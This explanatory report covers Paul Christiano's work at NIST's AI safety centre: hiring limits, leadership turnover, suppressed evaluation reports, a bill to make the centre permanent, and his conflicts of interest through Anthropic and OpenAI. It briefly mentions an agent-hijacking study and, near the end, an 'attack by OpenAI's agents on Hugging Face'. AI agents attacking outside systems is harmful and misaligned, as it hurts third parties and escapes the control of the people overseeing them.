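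Anything more specific about Christiano's own role is guesswork. The joint reports' title pages name the two institutes but no individual authors, and the hijacking study is credited only to "technical staff". The government's catalogue entry for the study's code, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, lists Tony Wang as the contact. Insurance Journal credited Kelly, the director, with overseeing the institute's early work and reaching the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The British institute helped develop the methods and ran many of the tests itself.

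His part in the later evaluations is even less clear. Kelly left in February 2025, and Christiano moved from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser, but no public announcement gives the date of his move. The DeepSeek and Kimi K3 reports are therefore better evidence about the institute he helped to build than about his own work.

The fullest public description of Christiano's government work comes from the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment to its board. The foundation said he had worked on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities with national security implications, and on ways to reduce the risks. This fits his job description but does not mention a particular test or decision. Nobody who served with him at NIST appears to have publicly described his work, favourably or otherwise. In the announcement, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, praised Christiano's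 technical judgement and experience in government, but Taylor had not worked with him there and was explaining his appointment to the board.

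## What makes it hard for a standards agency to recruit and keep people from AI laboratories?

NIST hired Christiano, who had worked at a leading AI company, but it had little money to hire more people like him. Those who did join soon worked under a new president, and by late 2026 the institute had changed its name twice and lost two directors who together served less than four months.

### Money, pay and hiring rules

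NIST was "short on cash" when Christiano arrived, according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of Biden's AI order. The institute had up to $10 million. If an experienced researcher costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people for one year and leave nothing for computing or outside contractors.

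NIST has more freedom over pay than many agencies. It sorts jobs into a few broad pay bands, and managers can set a new scientist's salary anywhere within the band. But a federal ceiling still applies, which was $191,900 a year for most career staff in 2024. In 2016, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, it paid its co-founder Ilya Sutskever about $1.9 million, according to its tax filing. Sutskever was one of the most sought-after researchers in the field, so the gap between laboratory and government pay was smaller for most people, but the leading companies have become far richer since then.

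Pay was probably less of an obstacle for Christiano. He had left OpenAI three years earlier to start a nonprofit, so the government did not have to compete with a large company's salary. It would have been harder to recruit someone who still worked at such a company and stood to lose shares as well as salary.

The government had more success speeding up hiring. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, gave agencies "direct hire" authority for several types of AI job, which lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants and make an offer as soon as they find a qualified person. Lawfare noted that by October 2024 the White House had reported the hiring of 250 AI specialists across the government. Direct hire did not raise the pay ceiling, and Commerce has not said whether it used the authority for Christiano.

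NIST's buildings were another problem. In 2023 a National Academies committee found that most of the agency's research facilities fell short of the Commerce Department's standards for acceptable condition. Leaks and power cuts affect a laser laboratory more than people who test AI models on remote servers, but they gave NIST's other scientists a reason to resent any new programme that competed with repairs for money.

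### The British comparison

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department adds an allowance for technical skills to the ordinary civil service salary and has advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000. That is close to the American pay ceiling at recent exchange rates, so the British institute's advantage does not seem to come from paying each researcher much more.

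The British institute has a far larger budget. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that it had almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff. In November the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put the British budget at about eight times the American one. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million a year that Congress provides, while Transformer added half of a $10 million loan that the American institute is spending over two years, for a total of about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

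British officials also seem to listen to their institute more than American officials listen to theirs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Like the American institute, though, it cannot order a company to do anything. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American one had. Those documents cover only a few models, and the American institute had earlier helped to find two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agents.

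Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and favours a stronger American institute. But its budget figures agree with those of the Associated Press, which has no such connection. The British example suggests that a government can build a large testing team without matching AI companies' salaries, if it pays for enough posts and uses the results.

### The threatened dismissals of February 2025

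Trump revoked Biden's AI order soon after he took office on 20 January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February after a year in the post. She gave no public reason for leaving, though CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that she was confident the institute's future was "bright". Laurie Locascio had already left NIST at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent leader.

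The greater threat was to the staff, because new federal employees usually serve a probationary period, often a year, in which an agency can dismiss them much more easily than employees who have completed it. On Trump's first day in office, the Office of Personnel Management sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing people on probation. According to Lawfare, 497 dismissals were planned at NIST in February, about 15% of the agency's staff.

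Virtually all of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy. A rule aimed at the newest employees in every agency would therefore have removed nearly all of them, even without singling out AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, called the institute "effectively done for".

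That prediction was wrong. Hyperdimensional reported that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", and the personnel office later added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire anyone. The institute later published evaluations under Trump, which required staff.

The number of people who left the institute is not publicly known, because neither NIST nor Commerce has published a count. Kelly's departure is certain, and the Associated Press mentioned others in 2026 without giving a number. The figure of 497 describes a plan for the whole agency, so it does not measure the institute's losses. A record of dismissals would also leave out people who resigned because they expected to be fired. The evidence suggests that no mass dismissal took place, but it does not rule out damage from the episode. Afterward, a researcher considering a move from an AI company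 would have known that a federal job could be at risk throughout its first year, however good their work was.

### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

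The duties Lutnick listed were less of a break with the past than his language. The centre would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers to national security. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, also the main subjects of the 2024 tests. The duties he added had more to do with competition. The centre would assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

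The new mission dropped the emphasis on working with universities and civil society. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, traced this change to the Biden years. At NIST's first workshop on the institute in November 2023, she had asked NIST to include concerns such as bias in every working group. NIST did not, and it later turned the proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

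Many of the existing staff could still do the work they had come to do. Hyperdimensional, which supported keeping the institute, said that most of them worried about catastrophic risks rather than bias or misinformation. A researcher who had left an industry job to test whether models could help with cyber attacks could continue after the institute was renamed, but someone who had joined to study discrimination had less reason to stay.

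Christiano stayed for more than two years. In July 2026 Transformer still described him as head of AI safety, and wrote that the centre was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. The following month he announced that he was returning to the Alignment Research Center but would keep working in government one day a week. His long service is the best evidence that NIST could keep a prominent researcher through a change of president, though it is only one case.

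### Collin Burns

The administration had more trouble filling the top job. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre. He never settled into the role, and there are two accounts of why.

| Question | The Washington Post's account, as other outlets relayed it | The Commerce Department's account, as The Daily Signal reported it |
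|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started? | Yes; he was out after four days | He was still going through onboarding |
| Who made the decision? | The White House | Commerce |
| What was the reason? | He had worked for Anthropic | The department "decided to move in a different direction" |

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published on 23 April in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave the Commerce Department's version and cited unnamed sources for the change of plan. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and a spokesman said the department had selected Chris Fall, a science administrator from Trump's first term, as the next director.

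According to a later summary of the Post's version by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the White House had someone ask Burns to resign after it "realized" that he had worked for Anthropic. If so, whoever approved him had missed or ignored that Anthropic was his most recent employer.

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Yet the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had given only about 40 organisations access to it. The government seems to have been relying on Anthropic's most powerful model in the same month it turned away one of the company's former researchers.

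The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. New employees often spend their first days on paperwork and briefings, so Burns could have been four days into the job and still in onboarding. Commerce could also have formally made a decision that the White House had demanded. According to a note at the end of Mitchell's article, an earlier version "said that Burns would leave CAISI", which implies that he had already joined. The Associated Press also wrote in November that the centre had hired its director and fired him within days.

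Commerce has never publicly confirmed that Anthropic was the reason for Burns's removal, but it has given no other explanation. Many later reports add little because they rely on the Post. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* stated the Anthropic explanation as fact, while Transformer wrote more cautiously that people attributed the decision "in part" to hostility towards the company. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said only that "many believe" it. The timing and the feud make the explanation likely, and Commerce's silence does not weaken it. There is no public evidence that anyone found fault with Burns's ability.

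### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had a very different background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science from 2019 to 2021, according to his official record there. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) also lists senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He was advising Commerce's deputy secretary when he got the job. He knew how to manage government science, but his listed career includes no work at an AI company.

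The centre gained some access during his tenure. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that later that month Commerce removed the section of its website describing them, without explanation. The removal does not show that the department cancelled the agreements.

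Fall had little influence over the biggest decision of those months, Commerce's use of export controls in June to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. His staff had apparently tested one of the models days before, and he was briefed on its abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle among people closer to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. A researcher who gives up a large salary hoping to shape government decisions might find this lack of influence harder to accept than the lower pay.

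Fall resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, would also serve as the centre's acting director.

A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. Its spokesman had not mentioned this in April, when he called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. NDTV noted that the administration had given no reason for the resignation. Khanna's letter referred to reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but there is much less public evidence for this in Fall's case than in Burns's.

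Commerce said in July that it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks" and that Raman had been reviewing candidates. On 8 November, nearly four months later, the Associated Press reported that the post still had no permanent director, and none has been publicly announced since. Two failed appointments in one spring and summer probably made the job harder to fill. Any candidate from an AI company would have to consider whether the administration might fall out with that company too.

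### The halt to published reports

By the time Fall left, the centre had also lost much of its freedom to publish. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's new AI order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the report and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

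There was a serious argument for some secrecy. Mythos had raised fears that a model could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed report on how it could do so might help them too. But the centre had published earlier results without showing attackers what to do. An instruction to stop all reports also covers findings that carry no such danger, such as that a model is worse than its developer claims.

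The order also gave the most sensitive work to other agencies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency would jointly set up classified tests. The cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff under Trump. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the centre already did.

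The centre's assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, after the instruction to pause. In August, Khanna complained mainly about missing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish where appropriate. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

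The halt in publication matters for recruitment because researchers build their careers on published work. A scientist who spends two years on tests that nobody outside the government can read has little to show a future employer. NIST could once partly make up for lower pay by letting researchers publish, an advantage over companies that keep their best results secret. The halt also removed a safeguard against biased testing.

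### The second renaming and the move towards the White House

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the government changed its terminology in the autumn of 2026. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified on 30 September. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Lutnick published a new list of duties with the centre's 2025 name, but nobody appears to have published one with this name.

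A change in who supervised the staff was more important. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Information did not name the three officials. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

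In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. The timing fits the Post's account of a White House already interested in who ran the centre, but it does not prove that either man had a part in Burns's removal.

In November, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The AP's story and The Information's both rely mainly on anonymous sources, but they describe a change in the same direction, and The Information had sources in both the White House and the Commerce Department.

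Critics feared that political staff would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He pointed to the leadership of Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates federal work on AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists Clayton as its head and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among its members.

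Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The Mythos experience gives this some support, because the centre had tested the model but had little say in what happened next. Decision-makers are less likely to overlook a tester who reports directly to them, but they can also pressure that tester more easily. Such pressure might damage NIST's reputation for neutrality, which was one of the few things it could offer that an AI company could not.

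Evaluators also had other places to work by then. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, were promoting independent firms that check companies' safety practices. These firms can set their own salaries, but the companies they check can restrict their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what part government testing was supposed to play if companies were also setting up their own evaluations. NIST needs a good answer if it wants to recruit people who could do similar work elsewhere for more money.

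### The bill to make the centre permanent

An administration created the centre, so a later one could close it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026, could remove some of this uncertainty by establishing the centre in law. Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, one of the bill's first sponsors, had both signed the December 2023 letter criticising NIST's plans for AI safety research.

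The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had provided for 2026. That figure is a limit, and Congress would still have to vote the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget to an agency trying to recruit from AI companies.

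The bill would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, partly because Commerce exists to promote business and might hesitate to publish bad news about American companies. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience with secret work.

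Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have given the centre $100 million and a stronger role. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire auditors licensed by the centre. Licensing would have given the centre's staff some power over who checked the companies. But the draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, and Transformer reported that objections from most Democrats had left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

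There is no public record of a vote by the full House on the smaller bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. The smaller bill's sponsors could reintroduce it, and the unanimous committee vote suggests it would have support in both parties. However, cooperation between the parties on AI was under some strain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead with a revised version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, without her co-author, Obernolte.

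A law would make it harder to abolish the centre, and a secure budget would help it make long-term job offers. Neither would necessarily have saved Burns's appointment, because the White House could still reject a candidate over a former employer unless Congress also limited the president's power to choose or remove the director.

### The objections of 2024 and 2026

Commerce chose a former OpenAI researcher for a senior post in both 2024 and 2026, and both choices met opposition inside the government. NIST's career staff, who distrusted Christiano's links to effective altruism, reportedly threatened to resign over his appointment in 2024. The reported objection to Burns in 2026 came from political leaders, who were at odds with a company he had worked for.

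The people who objected to Burns in 2026 had much more power than the NIST scientists who objected to Christiano. The scientists could complain to a reporter or quit, but they could not stop Raimondo from appointing him. Her department gave the news first to Axios, whose article included praise from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar said the choice showed that Commerce wanted to deal with AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way", which addressed the complaint about objectivity without mentioning it. The 2026 objection came from above Commerce, and the department thanked Burns and named someone else.

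The evidence is also better for 2026, because Burns undeniably lost the post, while the threats of 2024 had no visible effect. But in both cases the public knows the objectors' motives only through anonymous sources.

An official's former employer can be a legitimate concern. Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, and he might have favoured old colleagues or held shares in the company. Agencies normally handle such conflicts by making officials sell their shares or withdraw from certain decisions. No public record shows that the White House considered either remedy, and the feud with Anthropic suggests that it was more worried about loyalty than fair testing.

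Christiano had himself been a trustee at Anthropic, yet he was working at the centre before Burns arrived and after Burns left. The White House may have cared only about the director, who represents the centre in public, or it may not have known about Christiano's past role. In either case, the administration did not apply a general rule against people with ties to Anthropic. A researcher considering a move from an AI company to NIST could not have told from these two cases which past jobs would disqualify them.

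## Did his ties to AI developers create a conflict of interest?

Christiano had worked for OpenAI and helped oversee Anthropic before he tested both companies' models for the government. In 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board while still advising the government.

Officials have a conflict of interest when an outside tie could pull against their public duty, even if it doesn't change what they do. They have an appearance problem when a reasonable outsider would doubt their impartiality. A finding of favouritism requires evidence that they helped the company. The public record suggests that Christiano had an appearance problem over Anthropic in 2024 and has had an actual conflict over OpenAI since September 2026, which he manages by staying out of certain government work. It contains no evidence that he favoured either company.

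| Date | Organisation | Christiano's tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | OpenAI | Employee who led alignment research |
| Before March 2023 | Alignment Research Center | Founder of the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 with OpenAI's permission |
| 2023 to April 2024 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee |
| From 9 September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Member of the board and of its Safety and Security Committee |
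| From 9 September 2026 | OpenAI Group PBC | Non-voting observer on the board |

### The Anthropic trusteeship

In 2023 Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose some of the company's directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic listed Christiano among the first five trustees and said that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. The company required trustees to be "financially disinterested" because it wanted them to weigh the public's interests alongside those of its shareholders.

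The trustees had no shares in Anthropic, Time reported in May 2024. The trust held a special class of shares, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by advisers who had helped design the trust, described the shares' financial claim as very small.

Christiano's influence over Anthropic therefore came from votes rather than money, and it may have been slight. Anthropic announced the first director chosen by the trust only in late May 2024, after he had left the trust. Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust or change its powers. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' consent.

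Anthropic said he "stepped down in April 2024 to take a new role" at the institute. He told Time by email that he had resigned before starting the job. He was therefore still a trustee on 7 March, when VentureBeat reported that NIST expected to appoint him, but the conflict rules apply to federal employees, not candidates.

According to the same notice, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had left the trust in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Christiano probably had a similar concern, because federal law would have made it risky for him to stay, but the notice mentions only his new job as the reason he left.

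### What the rules forbid

The main rule is a criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which forbids federal employees to take a personal and substantial part in a government matter if they know that they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice can count as taking part. The law also covers the financial interests of an employee's spouse and minor children, of any organisation the employee serves as a director, trustee or employee, and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating about a job. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an archived guide from the Office of Government Ethics, explains that there must be a close causal link between the government matter and the financial interest.

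A trustee can break this law without standing to gain personally. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to Trustees of Private Trusts* (2001) that trustees do not normally have a personal stake in a trust's property, but that the trust is still an organisation they serve. If Christiano had remained a trustee, he could have committed a crime by working on a test that affected the value of the trust's Anthropic shares.

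Christiano's resignation made a waiver unnecessary, but he might have obtained one. The official who appoints an employee can decide in writing, and in advance, that an interest is too small to affect the employee's work. The trust's tiny financial claim would have made a waiver easier to justify.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) adds separate ethics rules on impartiality and on seeking other jobs. Under the impartiality rule, employees have a "covered relationship" with any person or organisation they have served as a director or trustee within the last year. If that person or organisation is involved in a matter, and a reasonable observer would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of it unless the agency gives permission. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

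Section 208 also applies to part-time advisers. Many of them are "special Government employees", a group the law explicitly names, who normally work no more than 130 days a year. Christiano's one day a week would fit that limit, though neither he nor NIST appears to have said whether he belongs to the group. His status could matter more for his pay, because the ban on accepting outside money for government work applies to ordinary federal employees but not to special ones.

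The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which lets an official keep an outside position by formally withdrawing from government work that affects it.

### What is known about 2024

Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, so his old job there was well outside the one-year period. That job would have created a conflict under section 208 only if he still had a financial interest in the company, such as equity he had earned as an employee. There is no public account of whether he did.

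The Anthropic trusteeship was much more recent, and the one-year period lasted until April 2025. During that time the institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published its study of hijacked agents, which used the same model. An outsider could reasonably have questioned Christiano's impartiality. A lawyer might argue that he had served the trust and not Anthropic itself, but the trust existed to choose Anthropic's directors.

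NIST may have given him permission to work on Anthropic's models, or his colleagues may have handled them without him. His NIST staff page mentioned neither the trusteeship nor a recusal. There is no public record of his shareholdings or of any waiver. An agency has to release a section 208 waiver only when someone asks for it, so one could exist without having been published.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies with testing agreements in 2024, so a full recusal would have kept the head of AI safety out of half of that programme.

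He also had a personal connection to Anthropic. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), a South Korean report drawing on the Financial Times, said he and Dario Amodei were close in the mid-2010s and lived together. The impartiality rule covers current members of an employee's household but not former housemates, so this did not automatically create a covered relationship. Some people would still find this connection more worrying than a trusteeship that came with no shares.

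In the first joint evaluation, the evaluators tuned their software mainly for Anthropic's Sonnet, which could suggest favouritism. But Sonnet was the model they had set out to test, and they disclosed the problem themselves. Two months later the institute published its successful attacks on Sonnet, which it would have had reason to withhold if it wanted to protect Anthropic. The reports name no authors, so they are only weak evidence about Christiano's own conduct.

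### The seat on OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board. The foundation is a nonprofit that controls the commercial company OpenAI Group PBC and owns a significant share of it. Christiano attends the company's board meetings but has no vote there. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported, imprecisely, that he was joining both boards.

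His seat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gives him a say in what the company releases. The committee makes the final decision on new models such as Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

News reports disagreed about whether he had left the government. Axios wrote in the past tense that he "served" as a senior adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Financial News wrote that he had left the centre but still advised a government safety office in the Commerce Department. The centre and the office were the same place, which Financial News apparently did not realise.

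He had given up his leading role at the centre. By June 2026 his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a technical adviser to the centre. In July Christiano used the same title on his own website and wrote that he had "previously" been its technical lead, so Transformer's description of him that month as head of AI safety was out of date. The foundation listed him as a current senior technical adviser in September, as did BetaKit in October.

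Holding both positions gave him a conflict of the kind described in section 208, which treats the foundation's financial interests as his own whenever he acts for the government, even if the foundation pays him nothing. The foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that, as a senior technical adviser, he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The administration kept him on with this arrangement less than five months after turning Collin Burns away, reportedly because Burns had worked at Anthropic.

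The recusal covers government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations, and also tests of models from Anthropic, Google or any other company. Financial News mentioned only the work related to OpenAI. The foundation did not explain why the recusal extends to other companies' models, but a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI, and the centre often uses OpenAI's models for comparison, as in its report on DeepSeek. Evaluators may also see a competitor's model before its release, which a member of OpenAI's board should not do.

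The recusal removes most of the work that Commerce hired Christiano to do in 2024. He could still advise on statistical methods, research priorities, recruitment, or security guidance for the many businesses that use AI. It is less clear whether he could work on guidance for the few companies that build frontier models, because it could directly affect OpenAI's costs. Somebody would also have to decide when advice on testing models becomes part of an evaluation. There is no public list of his remaining duties.

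It is also unclear when the recusal began. The ethics rules, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, count a directorship held alongside a federal job as "employment". Christiano would therefore have had to stay out of matters affecting OpenAI from when he began negotiating for the seat, not just from 9 September. The dates of those talks are not public.

The footnote covers only his government role, so it does not keep him out of committee discussions about how OpenAI should respond to the centre's findings. He also presumably learned things about competitors' models during his years leading the centre's technical work. Federal employees may not use confidential government information for private benefit, but he would still have that knowledge after recusing himself.

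### Recruiting officials

Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies were hiring people from government and universities to influence regulation, while sharply increasing their political donations. It named no critics but gave examples. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, became a director of Anthropic in February. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI назначи бившия военен министър на САЩ за съветник по националната сигурност* reported that OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, in November to advise on national security.

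Officials who hope for such a job may go easy on the companies they oversee. Nothing public suggests that Christiano did, but the centre has stopped publishing, so its recent work is hard to check. A company can also benefit from the reputation of the person it appoints. If one of the best-known pessimists about AI sits on OpenAI's safety committee, his presence may reassure regulators even if he changes nothing.

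On the day his appointment to the OpenAI board was announced, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He asked people to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not think that the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". Raj's headline, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, singled out OpenAI, but Christiano's criticism was of the whole industry.

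The foundation, which had an obvious interest in defending the appointment, called him an independent voice and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". A better defence is that useful oversight requires both technical knowledge and access. The Associated Press noted that a company can drop an outside evaluator. It is harder to exclude a member of the committee that approves releases, and someone who has run government tests will know what to ask for.

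Even directors with formal power can lose a dispute with a company. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but investors and staff got him reinstated within five days, and some of the directors who voted against him resigned. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued in an article quoted by Time that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, especially under "immense profit incentives". If they are right, Christiano's seat at OpenAI is a poor substitute for the government testing he has had to give up.

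His board seat has not stopped him from warning about AI in public. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that in his November lectures in Toronto, he used the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example of the danger. But when he spoke to BetaKit and other media in October, he did not discuss particular companies' decisions, including OpenAI's. Board members normally keep such opinions confidential, so the public may hear a great deal from him about the industry's risks without learning whether he thought a particular OpenAI model was safe to release.
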